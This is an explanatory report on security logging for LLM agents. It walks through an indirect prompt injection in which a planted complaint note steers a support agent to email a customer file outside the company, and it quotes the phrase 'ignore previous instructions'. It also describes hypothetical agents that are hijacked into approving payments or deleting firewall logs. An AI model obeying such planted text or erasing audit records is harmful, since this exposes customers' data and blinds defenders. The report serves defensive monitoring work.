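# Security telemetry from AI infrastructure built on large language models

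## The components, their records and the work of a security operations centre

A large language model (LLM) is a program that reads text and produces more of it. Companies usually build LLMs into applications such as customer chat, coding assistants and agents. In an agent, the model chooses actions and other software carries them out. These applications also have components that look up documents, forward prompts to the company that hosts the model, run commands and check permissions. Each component can keep a log. Defenders read these logs to detect attacks or reconstruct them afterwards, and logs used this way are called security telemetry.

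In most large organisations, a security operations centre (SOC) reads security records. This team monitors systems, investigates alerts and responds to incidents. SOCs developed their methods for firewalls, servers and staff computers. LLM applications produce different kinds of records, and much of the published advice on those records comes from companies that sell tools for reading them.

### What a SOC does with logs

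According to *Building a Security Operations Centre (SOC)*, guidance from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the role of a SOC is to limit the damage from attacks that get past preventive controls by detecting and responding to them.

A security operations centre starts by collecting records. *Build an SOC*, from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NL), lists servers, firewalls, web applications, antivirus software and industrial control systems as sources. Staff computers usually run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records processes, files and network connections on the machine. The research prototype in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) includes endpoint software that collects process events, log lines, file changes and, on Windows, changes to the registry, where the operating system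 keeps its settings.

The SOC collects these records in a security information and event management system (SIEM), where it searches them and runs detection rules. The records arrive in different formats. In its guidance on SIEM platforms, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, gives the example that one product may store the address a connection came from as "src_ip" and another as "sourceAddress". Recorded times can also differ because clocks are set to different time zones. Names and times must be converted to a common form, or a search on one name will miss records that use the other.

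Once the records share a form, the SIEM can run rules over them. Some rules need only one record, such as a login by an account that should have been closed. Others depend on correlation, which links records from different systems that concern the same action, person or incident. A SOC might want an alert when an account signs in from a new country and then downloads a thousand files within the hour. The sign-in is in the identity system's log and the downloads are in the file store's, so the rule works only if the SIEM can match the account across both logs.

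NCSC describes the output as a stream of alerts for triage. An analyst decides whether an alert deserves attention, gathers the surrounding records, estimates how far the attacker got and starts the response, which may mean disconnecting a computer from the network, blocking an address or revoking a key. CREST, which accredits security companies, also includes a review of the incident among these duties in its *SOC Critical Function Guide* (2022).

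A SIEM can fail without anyone noticing. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an organisation that forwards logs from only 10 of its 12 directory servers, the machines that hold accounts and permissions, so no rule will ever fire on the other two. A failed query often returns an empty result, which looks the same as a search that found nothing suspicious. Too much data also causes problems, because loose rules applied to large volumes produce false alarms, and analysts who see false alarms all day miss the real ones. The agency finds too much data more common than too little. It also warns that rules need a baseline of normal activity, which takes at least several weeks to build, and that the activity of an intruder who is already inside during those weeks may become part of the baseline.

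### One request through five components

Suppose that a retailer gives its customer service staff a support agent, and that an employee types in a request to summarise a complaint.

The request goes first to the agent runtime, the software that calls the model, runs the tools the model selects and returns the results to the model in a loop. In Matsuzaki's *Securing AI agents*, a post by the monitoring company Datadog, the agent builds a prompt from new input, whatever it has kept from earlier in the conversation and the developer's standing instructions. It then either sends the prompt to the model or runs a tool, and the loop repeats until there is a final answer for the user.

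The agent needs background to summarise the complaint, so the runtime queries a vector store, a database that finds passages with similar meanings by comparing lists of numbers computed from the text. The store returns five passages. Four are the complaint itself, two earlier emails from the customer and the refund policy. The fifth is a note that somebody outside the company submitted through the public complaints form a month before. The search found it because it concerns the same product and fault. Halfway down, it contains an instruction to email the customer's file to an outside address.

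The runtime puts all five passages into the prompt and sends it to the model gateway, a server that forwards requests from applications to model providers and can authenticate, filter and log them. In *Splunking the LLM Gateways. Search Head Meets Prompt Head*, written for the SIEM vendor Splunk, Soto calls the gateway a chokepoint for model traffic. This is true as long as no application bypasses it. Splunk can read logs from the gateway products LiteLLM and Bifrost.

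The model replies with a tool call instead of a summary. A tool call is a structured request for the runtime to run a function, command or outside service. This one names the email function, with the outside address as recipient and the customer's file as attachment. The runtime passes it to a tool server, the program that connects the agent to the company's mail system. (Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to outside tools and data sources.) Before executing the call, the tool server submits it to a policy engine, a component outside the model that allows or blocks actions according to written rules. One rule forbids sending customer files outside the company, so the policy engine blocks the call. The refusal goes back to the model, which writes an ordinary summary on the next turn of the loop. The employee reads the summary and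 opens the next complaint.

The planted note is a prompt injection, an attack in which text that a model reads contains instructions the model then follows. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for NCSC, traces the weakness to how a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. Nothing inside the model separates the developer's instructions from the material it should only process. In a direct injection, the attacker types into the system. The attack on the support agent was indirect, because the attacker had no access to the agent and only wrote something it later read. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem. He advises accepting that some risk remains and limiting what the system can do by means that do not depend on a model.

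The policy engine is a limit of this kind. Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring company Coralogix, describes a similar arrangement in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* (2026). His company checks every proposed action against the agent's identity, the target, the environment, the data's classification and the current authorisation. A read-only query may pass automatically, a change may need approval, and a destructive action can be blocked.

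By the time the employee has her summary, five products have each written a record.

| Component | Product that writes the record | Main fields | Question that only this record settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime | The agent framework, or a managed service such as Amazon Bedrock Agents | Session, user, order of steps, model calls, tool calls, final answer | Which employee's request set off the chain, and in what order did the steps follow? |
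| Vector store | The database, or the retrieval service in front of it | Query, time, passages returned, their source documents, similarity scores | Where did the planted text come from, and which other requests retrieved it? |
| Model gateway | A gateway such as LiteLLM or Bifrost | Application, user, model, provider, number of tokens, cost, status, filter results, sometimes the text | What did the gateway send to the model, and which provider processed it? |
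| Tool call | The tool server for the mail system | Function name, arguments, calling identity, time, result | Did the email function run, and with what recipient and attachment? |
| Policy engine | The policy service | Requested action, rule version, decision | Which rule stopped the email? |

The right-hand column applies when each component logs only its own part, but developers can set up logging differently. Soto claims that in a properly instrumented system the gateway can also capture retrievals, tool calls and their consequences. In the support example, though, the gateway forwards prompts and replies, so its log would include the refusal only because the runtime reports it to the model in the next prompt. The log would omit anything the runtime leaves out of the prompt, unless the runtime sends it there separately.

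Lists of what an organisation should record tend to cover all five rows of the table. TechTarget's advice for heads of security, *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, recommends recording the user or agent, the model version, the input, the model's reasoning, the data and systems it reached, the output, the tool calls and whether each action succeeded. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes a log entry that would combine several of these for a single tool call: the session and user, the agent's plan at that moment, the permission token it used and the version of the policy that authorised it. An investigator could then search a session for every tool call that used a given token after the plan had changed. This entry is only a proposal, and the products in the table do not share it.

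### What the usual alarms show

The logs that the SOC already collected before the company deployed the agent cover the same few moments. The web server logged a request to the support application and the status code 200, which means success. The identity system logged a valid sign-in from the employee's usual computer. EDR on that computer recorded a browser running and no malware, since none ran. The firewall logged encrypted traffic to the model provider, which company rules permit. The mail server has no entry because the email never went out.

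Help Net Security, introducing Assaraf's account, writes that an agent "can return 200s and still do harm". Earnest (2026) makes the same argument in *When AI agents go rogue*, written for OpenText, a company that sells security software. He argues that an agent that goes wrong still logs in correctly and uses approved interfaces, so an analyst finds no malware or failed logins. He mentions documented cases of prompt injection but doesn't identify them, so his argument is more an informed opinion than a finding.

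Government agencies without a product to sell reach a similar view. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent, gains the agent's broad permissions, and then changes contracts and approves payments. Every entry in the audit log carries the name of a trusted agent, so the log looks legitimate and detection is delayed.

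The refusal is the one record that stands out in the support example. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine the attack. On its own, though, the refusal shows only that the support agent, acting for a particular employee, tried to send a customer's file to an outside address and that a rule stopped it. An analyst with only that entry would have good reason to suspect the employee. The fifth passage clears her, but the policy engine never received it. Without the retailer's rule, there would be no refusal, and the mail server would hold one more outgoing message from an account that sends hundreds a day.

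Matsuzaki ran a comparable attack on a working agent. A user asked for a summary of a GitHub issue that contained an instruction to fetch a secret. The agent fetched a dummy credential and put it in its answer. Matsuzaki had switched off blocking to watch the attack run to the end. Datadog's own checking product assessed six points in the loop. It rated the user's request and the first tool call safe, and the text of the issue, the call for the secret, the returned secret and the final answer unsafe. A SOC that kept only users' requests would therefore have found no sign of the attack.

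He also tried the attack on an agent whose loop ran inside Amazon's managed service. There the developer's code received the details of the current tool call without the surrounding conversation, so it could inspect what a tool returned but could not judge whether the call made sense. Datadog sells the product that came out ahead on visibility in this comparison. The demonstration used one attack and no harmless requests, so it gives no false alarm rate.

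### How these records differ from ordinary application logs

Most fields in an ordinary application log, such as status codes, addresses and account names, are short and have a fixed form, so a rule can test them directly. In an agent's records, the attack may be a polite English sentence in any field that holds text. David C warns against filters that look for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. A record of only a prompt's length and time will not reveal the sentence, so the organisation needs content capture, which means also recording the text of prompts, answers, tool arguments and tool results.

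If the SOC uses an LLM to help read its logs, any instruction planted in the captured text reaches a second model. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes telemetry as a channel that adversaries can write to. It cites work in which crafted requests left misleading telemetry, which led agents managing computer systems to compromise their own clusters. In that work, cleaning the telemetry according to its structure blocked these attacks without hurting normal performance. The prototype in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* has a filter between the SIEM and the model for the same reason.

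Agents are also hard to replay. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that identical prompts can lead to different actions, because models have a random element and because the surrounding context and environment change. If the employee repeats her request the next morning while an investigator watches, the vector store may return different passages, or the model may ignore the instruction this time. The previous day's records are then the only evidence of what happened. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, argue that this variability makes static auditing, which examines software without running it, ineffective. Their framework instead logs the agent while it runs, on what they call operational, cognitive and contextual surfaces, so that an investigator can follow its reasoning as well as its actions. The variability probably also makes baselines harder to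 establish, since two legitimate runs of the same task may use different tools.

The name in the log depends on whether the agent acts under a person's identity or a service's. If the support agent borrows the employee's permissions, the tool server records that she tried to send out a customer file. If it uses a service account that the whole department shares, the tool server records that the support service tried to send it, and nothing in that entry links the attempt to her request. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for the underlying pattern, in which somebody with few permissions gets a more privileged program to act for them.

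Some vendors now give agents their own identities. Scalzi (2026), in *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR*, reports that Microsoft's directory service does this for each agent it manages, with named owners and sign-in logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that every agent have a distinct identity with its own keys. A separate identity shows which agent acted but not at whose request, and in the support example that information would still have to come from the runtime.

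### Where an investigation can fail

A SOC investigating the refused email can fail because nobody made the record it needs, nobody can link that record to the others, or nobody can interpret it in time.

Missing records are the simplest case and perhaps the most common. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that an organisation which does not plan to keep prompts, tool calls and retrieved sources may be unable to prove what data an AI system accessed or how somebody manipulated it. Some gaps come from sampling. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out that an organisation which logs only every tenth step, or only the conversations that a filter flags, does not see the rest, and that an attacker can steer towards the agent with the least logging. Other gaps come from the design. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners observe that tools may run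 outside the boundary that the organisation monitors. They also describe agents that check a permission once, at start-up, and rely on that answer from then on. Such an agent would log one decision however many times it used the permission. In another of their scenarios, a malicious insider asks a maintenance agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent has the access to do both.

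Cost also plays a part, because vendors usually charge for a SIEM by log volume. Help Net Security's *A hollowed out data layer is making CISOs fly blind* (2026), a security industry opinion article, argues that SOCs have spent two years cutting log sources without checking which detections they disabled. It cites a survey by the training institute SANS in which 24% of security leaders named lack of visibility as their biggest barrier. It also cites Picus Security, which sells attack simulations and attributes half of detection rule failures to gaps in log collection. Neither figure is specific to AI systems.

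Suppose instead that all five records exist. The gateway has numbered its request, the vector store its query, the tool server its call and the policy engine its decision, each in its own series. If the runtime gave every component the same trace ID, an identifier shared by all records of one request, an analyst could find the five with one search. This works only if each product accepts the identifier and records it. Otherwise the analyst has to rely on timestamps, which can't single out one employee's request when forty employees use the agent in the same minute. The components may also come from different companies. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that a SIEM may have difficulty integrating logs from products outside its own vendor's range, and the 2026 guidance says that fragmented logs are likely to make it hard to establish which of several cooperating agents caused an error.

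Records that exist and match can still be of little use during an incident. Agent logs are bulky because they contain long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context. The same guidance describes much of this material as repetitive, loosely structured or irrelevant to oversight, and agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Shorter logs can leave out information that investigators need. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* gives the example of an entry showing that an agent called a function to delete records from an audit log table. Unless the entry also shows where the function's arguments came from, nobody can tell an administrator's instruction from an injected one. The refused email poses the same problem, since the outside address came from the fifth passage and the tool server's log has no field for an argument's source.

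Keeping every text in full would help, but *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* considers this too expensive at scale. It recommends identifiers, labels and hashes, with pointers to the content. *Clawed and Dangerous* also proposes hashes, but to keep private data out of the log. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. It lets an investigator check that a stored text has not changed, but it does not contain the text. An analyst with only the hash of the fifth passage could establish that three other employees' requests had retrieved the same note, but would have to find the note itself to learn that it was an attack.

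## A shared format for AI traces: the OpenTelemetry conventions

The support agent's five records would be much easier to join if every component labeled them with the same identifier and used the same field names. OpenTelemetry, an open standard with free tools for producing and sending telemetry, offers a way to do both. Developers use it to find faults in systems made of many services. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that in May OpenTelemetry reached the highest maturity level of its host, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. Its vocabulary for AI is much newer. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, dates the working group behind that vocabulary to April 2024.

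### Spans, traces and the request header

A span is the timed record of one operation, such as a database query or a call to a model. It has a name, a start time, an end time, a status and a list of attributes, which are named values such as the model used. It also has a unique span ID, a trace ID shared by every span of the same request, and a parent span ID that points to the operation that started it. Software uses the parent IDs to arrange the spans of a trace as a tree.

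Inside one program, the OpenTelemetry library remembers which span is open, so a new span gets its parent automatically. Between programs, the identifiers have to travel with the request. They usually do so in a header, one of the short labelled lines that precede the content of a web request. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) defined this header, `traceparent`, in its Trace Context standard. A typical value looks like this:

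`00-7c1e4b90a2d8f3561b0e9d47c85fa213-5e20b7c19f3ad864-01`

The first two digits are the version of the standard. The long number is the trace ID, the shorter one is the caller's span ID, and the last two digits hold flags, one of which shows whether the caller is keeping the trace.

When the support runtime calls the model gateway, it opens a span for the model call and sends that span's ID and the trace ID in the header. The gateway reads the header, opens its own span under the same trace ID and records the runtime's span as the parent. If the gateway calls another service, it sends a new header with the same trace ID and its own span ID. No service needs a record of the whole route, but each one has to read the header and pass on the trace ID.

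MCP complicates this because a tool server on the same computer may exchange messages with the runtime through standard input and output, which have no headers. The identifiers then have to go inside the message. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), written for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, describes separate OpenTelemetry conventions for MCP. They define one span for the client and one for the server, joined using W3C Trace Context. Wang cautions that not every MCP product produces these spans yet.

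### What the generative AI conventions record

Two products can both send valid OpenTelemetry data but use different names for the same fact, so OpenTelemetry has semantic conventions, which are agreed names and meanings for the fields. Most of the fields for generative AI begin with `gen_ai`. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define the main ones.

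| Span | Main fields recorded by default, where available | Fields that somebody must switch on |
|---|---|---|
| Model call (`chat`) | `gen_ai.provider.name`, `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model`, `gen_ai.response.id`, `gen_ai.conversation.id`, `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` |
| Agent run (`invoke_agent`) | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version`, `gen_ai.conversation.id` | The messages, as for a model call |
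| Search for passages (`retrieval`) | `gen_ai.data_source.id` | `gen_ai.retrieval.query.text`, `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` |
| Tool execution (`execute_tool`) | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id`, `gen_ai.tool.type` | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` |

The provider name in a span may be wrong, because the instrumentation (the code that produces the spans) can't always identify the provider. Many hosting platforms and proxies imitate OpenAI's interface, so a span may name OpenAI when another company's model produced the answer. OpenTelemetry suggests also checking the response model and the server address, which matters when an investigator has to establish which company received a customer's file.

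An agent span's kind indicates where the agent's loop ran. OpenTelemetry recommends `CLIENT` for remote services such as Amazon Bedrock Agents and `INTERNAL` for frameworks such as LangChain that run inside the application. Wang lists other operations, including `plan` and `invoke_workflow`, and notes that these spans do not expose a model's private reasoning.

The conventions also define events, which are more like ordinary log entries and have a time but no duration. One of them, `gen_ai.client.inference.operation.details`, can record the chat history, inputs and outputs separately from the trace. According to Wang, this event is off by default, and OpenTelemetry does not yet support events in every programming language. Another, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, records a score and explanation from a program that grades the model's output.

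If every component in the support example followed the conventions and passed on the header, the trace would look roughly like this:

```
POST /summarise                      support application
└─ invoke_agent support-agent        agent runtime
   ├─ retrieval complaints           runtime, querying the vector store
   ├─ chat model-a                   runtime, first model call
   │  └─ forward request             model gateway
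   ├─ execute_tool send_email        agent runtime
   │  └─ tools/call send_email       tool server
   │     └─ check permission         policy engine
   └─ chat model-a                   runtime, second model call
      └─ forward request             model gateway
```

The names "forward request" and "check permission" are invented. No operation in OpenTelemetry's list covers a policy decision, so the policy engine's developers would have to choose a name themselves.

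An analyst who starts from the refusal can follow the parent IDs up to the tool call, the agent run and the original web request, then look back down the tree and find that the agent searched the complaints just before the first model call. Parent IDs record only which operation started which, so the tree does not show that the fifth passage caused the email. The search, the model call and the tool execution all have the same parent. The link between them is in the text, because the passage entered the prompt and the model's reply contained the tool call. That reply and the `execute_tool` span share a tool call ID, so an analyst can match them exactly if the retailer captured the reply.

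### Why the text is off by default

Under the OpenTelemetry conventions, instrumentations should not record instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in. The conventions describe this text as sensitive and often large, and mention storage costs, regulation and the need for different access rules for operational and user data. A developer investigating why the support agent is slow rarely needs the customer's file, and the retailer may not want every developer to be able to read it.

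With default settings, the support trace would still contain the model, the token counts and a span named `execute_tool send_email`, plus an error type if the tool server reported the refusal as an error. The recipient and the attachment would be missing because they are tool arguments. The search span would include the name of the complaints collection but not the passages. A SOC could therefore tell that the agent had tried to send an email, but not whether the address was outside the company or where the instruction came from.

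The optional field `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` is much less sensitive than the others because it needs only an identifier and a relevance score for each passage, not the text. If the instrumentation allows separate switches, the retailer could turn on this field alone. An investigator could then use the fifth passage's identifier to look up the note in the vector store, unless someone had deleted or changed it.

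OpenTelemetry describes two ways to keep the full text. Putting it on the spans suits test systems, or production systems with manageable volumes whose storage meets the privacy rules. For production systems with more data or stricter privacy needs, it recommends storing the text elsewhere and leaving a reference on the span. A SOC could then search spans every day and open the text only during an investigation. But the reference has no standard form yet, only a "to do" note on OpenTelemetry's page, so a SIEM may need separate instructions for each product's references.

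Captured text can also be incomplete. The conventions let instrumentations filter or shorten messages, and some monitoring products limit the length of a value. Such a limit could easily cut off an instruction halfway down the last of five passages.

### How a trace breaks

Suppose the retailer's tool server is behind an old proxy that forwards only the headers it recognises, and `traceparent` is not one of them. The runtime opens its `execute_tool` span and sends the header, but the proxy removes it. The tool server receives a request with no trace ID, so it starts a new trace and passes the new ID to the policy engine, which records the refusal under it. The retailer now has two traces with nothing linking them. An analyst who searches from the refusal finds the tool server's service account but nothing about the employee, the complaint or the planted note. A tool server with no OpenTelemetry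 support causes a similar gap, except that there may be no second trace.

A model provider usually doesn't share its internal spans. The retailer's `chat` span records the call from outside, including its duration and a response ID that the retailer can quote when it asks the provider for help. This may be enough for a single model call, since the prompt and the answer both pass through the retailer's gateway. The gap is larger with a managed agent, because the whole loop may run on the provider's computers. The retailer's own instrumentation may then record a single `invoke_agent` span in place of the searches, model calls and tool calls inside it, and nobody at the retailer can see those steps unless the service exports them. Matsuzaki encountered a related limit in Amazon's managed service.

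Sampling deliberately discards spans because keeping every trace is expensive. Some systems decide whether to keep a trace when it begins and pass the decision on in the header's flags. The sampler can then use the operation, model and server address, which OpenTelemetry asks instrumentations to supply when a span starts, but it has no way to predict that a policy engine will refuse an email two seconds later. Tail sampling waits until the trace is complete and can then keep every trace with an error, including that of the refused email. A successful theft by the same route produces no error, so a sampler that keeps errors and slow requests would probably discard its trace.

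Tail sampling also has to hold unfinished traces in memory. It often runs in the OpenTelemetry Collector, a program that receives, processes and forwards telemetry. Datadog reports that any change to the Collector's configuration restarts all its components, and that the tail sampler then loses the traces it had accumulated. The OpenTelemetry project has accepted a proposal to restart only the affected parts. OpenTelemetry recommends running the upload step regardless of the sampling decision, so text in separate storage may remain after its span is dropped. The reference to that text is lost with the span.

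When a span is missing from the middle of a trace, its children still list its ID as their parent, so software can detect the gap. If a whole branch is missing, no children remain to reveal the gap. A SOC could check for missing branches by sending a harmless test request through the agent every hour and raising an alert if any expected span doesn't arrive.

A detection rule can also miss a complete trace because the field names differ. Version 1.37 of the conventions renamed `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to Greptime's list of changes. To slow the switch, OpenTelemetry tells existing instrumentations to keep using the version they already produce, 1.36 or earlier, unless the user sets the variable `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN`. Two teams at the retailer could therefore install the same library but send different fields because only one had set the variable.

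Groves (2026), an engineer at Datadog who tested the conventions with several products, describes teams that believed they were sending version 1.37 data but were sending older or non-standard fields. In his slides for the Observability Summit, he lists the products, including Vercel, which relies mainly on its own `ai` prefix, and Spring AI, which uses the correct names with the wrong data types. He recommends inspecting the raw spans and checking them with Weaver, an OpenTelemetry tool that can compare telemetry with the conventions. Datadog competes with some of the companies on his list, but the abstract of a talk at Open Source Summit Europe (2026) also describes the field as fragmented, with several conventions using incompatible names for the same things.

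One product can even produce two layouts. According to LiteLLM's *OpenTelemetry v1*, the gateway has by default put the request and response on its outer span since version 1.81.0, with no separate span for the model call. A newer integration follows the generative AI conventions, but the operator has to turn it on. A rule written for one layout may not match traces in the other.

### OpenInference

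OpenInference is the best known of the competing conventions and is maintained by Arize, which sells monitoring for AI applications. It uses the same spans, trace IDs and transport as OpenTelemetry, so an OpenInference trace will usually load into an OpenTelemetry product without an error. The field names differ, though. For instance, OpenInference puts the model in `llm.model_name`, while OpenTelemetry uses `gen_ai.request.model`. Unlike OpenTelemetry, OpenInference records inputs and outputs unless the user hides them. A SOC that receives its traces is therefore more likely to have the text of an attack, but also more likely to hold customer data that nobody decided to collect.

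Groves writes that OpenInference claims OpenTelemetry compatibility but does not produce the `gen_ai` fields. Both can be true if the claim refers only to the transport. Arize's *GenAI Conformance*, a set of instructions for its developers, describes an option that writes the `gen_ai` fields alongside OpenInference's own. It also describes tests that compare the result with OpenTelemetry's registry. Groves's description may be out of date for anyone who turns the option on.

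OpenInference and OpenTelemetry are moving closer together. In May 2026 the Collector gained a component that renames OpenInference fields to their OpenTelemetry equivalents, and does the same for OpenLLMetry, another competing convention. Companies can use it without changing their applications, but it cannot recover a value that the original instrumentation never recorded. Arize has also proposed donating its instrumentation code to OpenTelemetry. Datadog reports that the offer covers four programming languages and excludes OpenInference's conventions, so OpenTelemetry's names would remain the official ones.

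### Whether the conventions are finished

Sources disagree about whether the OpenTelemetry conventions for AI traces are stable. Business Tech Navigator reports that the working group released a stable specification in June 2026. Wang writes that on 21 August the conventions were still in development and their repository had no official release.

OpenTelemetry's own pages support Wang. *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* has the status label "Development", as does each `gen_ai` field in the attribute tables, although some general fields such as `error.type` are stable. These pages date from before June, when the project moved the conventions to a separate repository. The June issue of the Datadog newsletter describes the move as a way for the working group to make changes without waiting for the main release cycle, and does not mention a stable release. *Moved*, the notice OpenTelemetry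 left at the old address, also announces only a new location. A catalogue entry for the new repository listed 123 open issues on 22 May.

The article in Business Tech Navigator also uses `gen_ai.system`, which was several versions out of date by June, so its author probably did not work from the current text and may have mistaken the move to a new repository for a release. Wang's employer sells a gateway that exports this format and would benefit from a finished standard, which makes the admission more credible. There is less evidence for later months. Datadog's summaries of its monthly issues mention no stable release up to October, and neither do the ten blog posts that OpenTelemetry (2026) published from 29 October to 16 November. Both sources could have omitted a minor release, but the conventions were most likely still in development in mid-November 2026.

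Vendors can describe the conventions as more stable than the project's own tables do. OpenObserve, which sells a monitoring product, rates the core model-call fields as stable or close to it, which contradicts their label in those tables. This matters to a SOC because its rules depend on exact names. For example, version 1.41 made the tool's name a required part of the span name for a tool call. A rule that matched the old span name exactly would have stopped firing after an upgrade, without an error message.

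### Who authorised the action

A more basic objection is that the format serves developers looking for faults. *Inside the LLM Call*, OpenTelemetry's introduction to the subject, opens with an agent that took 45 seconds to answer and the question of whether the model, a slow tool or a retry was responsible. The conventions work well for such questions. For the refused email, they would record the agent's name and version, the model, the tool and the time each step took. They have no field for the employee who made the request, her permissions, anyone who approved the action or the version of the rule that stopped it. *Clawed and Dangerous* includes the permission token and the policy version in its proposed log entry to capture such details.

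OpenTelemetry accepts extra fields. Its general registry already includes `user.id`, which a developer can add to any span. Version 1.58 of the main specification, released in June, introduced context-scoped attributes. A program attaches a value once, and every span, log entry and metric it produces within that scope inherits the value. The support application could attach the employee's ID and an approval number at the start of her request, without its developers having to edit each place that creates a span. OpenTelemetry has also accepted a proposal that lets outside organisations publish their own machine-readable conventions, so a security body could define fields for authorisation.

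This reply is sound about the format, but most of the work remains. OpenTelemetry's libraries must first adopt context-scoped attributes. The scope also covers only one program, so the tool server would not receive the employee's ID unless the runtime sent it separately. And until companies agree on a common extension, the naming problem will return because each will invent its own name for the approval number.

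Security schemas are the other part of the reply, since they already have places for people and rules. The Elastic Common Schema (ECS) is the set of field names that Elastic uses in its search and SIEM products. Elastic gave it to OpenTelemetry in 2023 so that the two could merge. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), which Amazon, Splunk and other companies launched in 2022, defines common formats for security events so that products from different vendors can exchange them. A converter between OpenTelemetry and either schema first picks the spans that a SOC needs as security events. It then assigns each one a type, renames the fields and translates their values. For the refused email, the result might look like this:

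| Fact | OpenTelemetry | ECS | OCSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which request it belonged to | Trace ID | `trace.id` | `metadata.correlation_uid` |
| Which employee asked | No field in the generative AI conventions | `user.id` | `actor.user.uid` |
| What the agent tried to do | `gen_ai.tool.name` | `event.action` | `api.operation` |
| That the attempt failed | `error.type` | `event.outcome` | `status_id` |
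| Which rule applied | No field in the generative AI conventions | `rule.name`, `rule.version` | `actor.authorizations` |

The second and last rows support the reply, because both security schemas, ECS and OCSF, have fields for the employee and the rule. But if the runtime never recorded the employee and the policy engine's log is in another system, those fields will be empty because the converter won't have the values.

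Conversion can also lose information from the trace. If a converter keeps the trace ID but drops the parent IDs, the events stay grouped but lose their tree structure. Fields with no equivalent in the target format, such as token counts, may end up in a catch-all field that few rules search. If the converter selects only tool calls and errors, the search span stays in the developers' tracing system. The SOC would then receive an event for the refused email but would have to ask the developers for the search span that points to the planted note.

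## Model gateways: what LiteLLM, Bifrost and Snowflake's gateway record

The planted note also passes through the model gateway, because the runtime puts all five passages into the prompt. A gateway that stores prompts therefore has the text of the attack, even if the search span never leaves the developers' tracing system. It also logs which key the application used, which provider answered and how much the answer cost.

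### A request's path through LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that gives applications a single interface to many model providers. If the retailer uses LiteLLM, its administrators give the support application a virtual key, which works only at the gateway, and store the provider's real key on the gateway. LiteLLM's *StandardLoggingPayload Specification* lists the fields that the gateway can send to a logging tool after a request succeeds or fails.

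When a request arrives, the gateway checks its virtual key. The log entry contains a hash of that key and, if administrators have filled them in, the key's name, owner, team and organisation. It also contains the network address the request came from and any custom headers.

The gateway then picks a deployment, which is one configured copy of a model at a provider. The entry records the model name the application requested, the ID of the chosen deployment and the provider's web address, so an analyst can see whether the request went somewhere unexpected. If the provider returns an error, the entry includes the error code and the provider's name. The specification has no retry counter, but calls for the same request share a trace ID, so a retry should appear as an entry with an error followed by another entry with the same ID.

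The gateway can also run filters, which LiteLLM calls guardrails. The entry records each filter's name, its duration and one of five results: the filter found nothing, flagged the text but let it through, blocked or changed the text, failed to respond, or did not run.

The remaining fields record the tokens, the cost, the time taken, whether the answer came from the gateway's cache and, optionally, the full prompt and answer. The provider's log will have no entry to match a cached answer, because the gateway returns it without calling the provider.

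In the support example, the runtime calls the model twice, so the gateway writes two entries. With invented values, the main fields might look like this:

| LiteLLM field | First model call | Second model call |
|---|---|---|
| `trace_id` | `sup-20417` | `sup-20417` |
| `startTime` | 10:14:07 | 10:14:12 |
| `user_api_key_alias` | `support-agent` | `support-agent` |
| `end_user` | null | null |
| `requester_ip_address` | The runtime's server | The runtime's server |
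| `model` | `model-a` | `model-a` |
| `prompt_tokens` | 3,912 | 4,067 |
| `completion_tokens` | 48 | 210 |
| `response_cost` | $0.0125 | $0.0154 |
| `guardrail_status` | success | success |
| `messages` | Instructions, the employee's request and five passages | The same text, plus the tool call and the refusal |
| `response` | A call to `send_email` with the outside address | The summary |
| `mcp_tool_call_metadata` | null | null |

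The filter did not recognise the planted instruction and passed both prompts. An analyst will find the note in `messages` and the same outside address in `response`. This text is better evidence of what caused the email than the tree of spans. Without it, the log shows two successful calls that cost less than two cents each.

The second entry repeats the first prompt because the runtime resends the conversation on every turn. If an agent takes twenty turns, the gateway would store the same complaint twenty times. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* (Levine, Lejeail and Mooney), an account of Datadog's internal agents, cites figures from the company's customers. Average tokens per request more than doubled in a year for the median customer, and developers' standing instructions made up 69% of all input tokens. Much of what a gateway stores is therefore likely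 to be repeated instructions.

LiteLLM lets an operator turn logging on for some keys or teams and not others, so the SOC may not receive a record of every request. A caller can also add a header that disables a named logging tool for a single request. An attacker with a valid key could try the same header, so a SOC that receives its logs through one such tool could compare them with the gateway's spending table to look for missing requests.

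### Splunk's common form for LiteLLM and Bifrost

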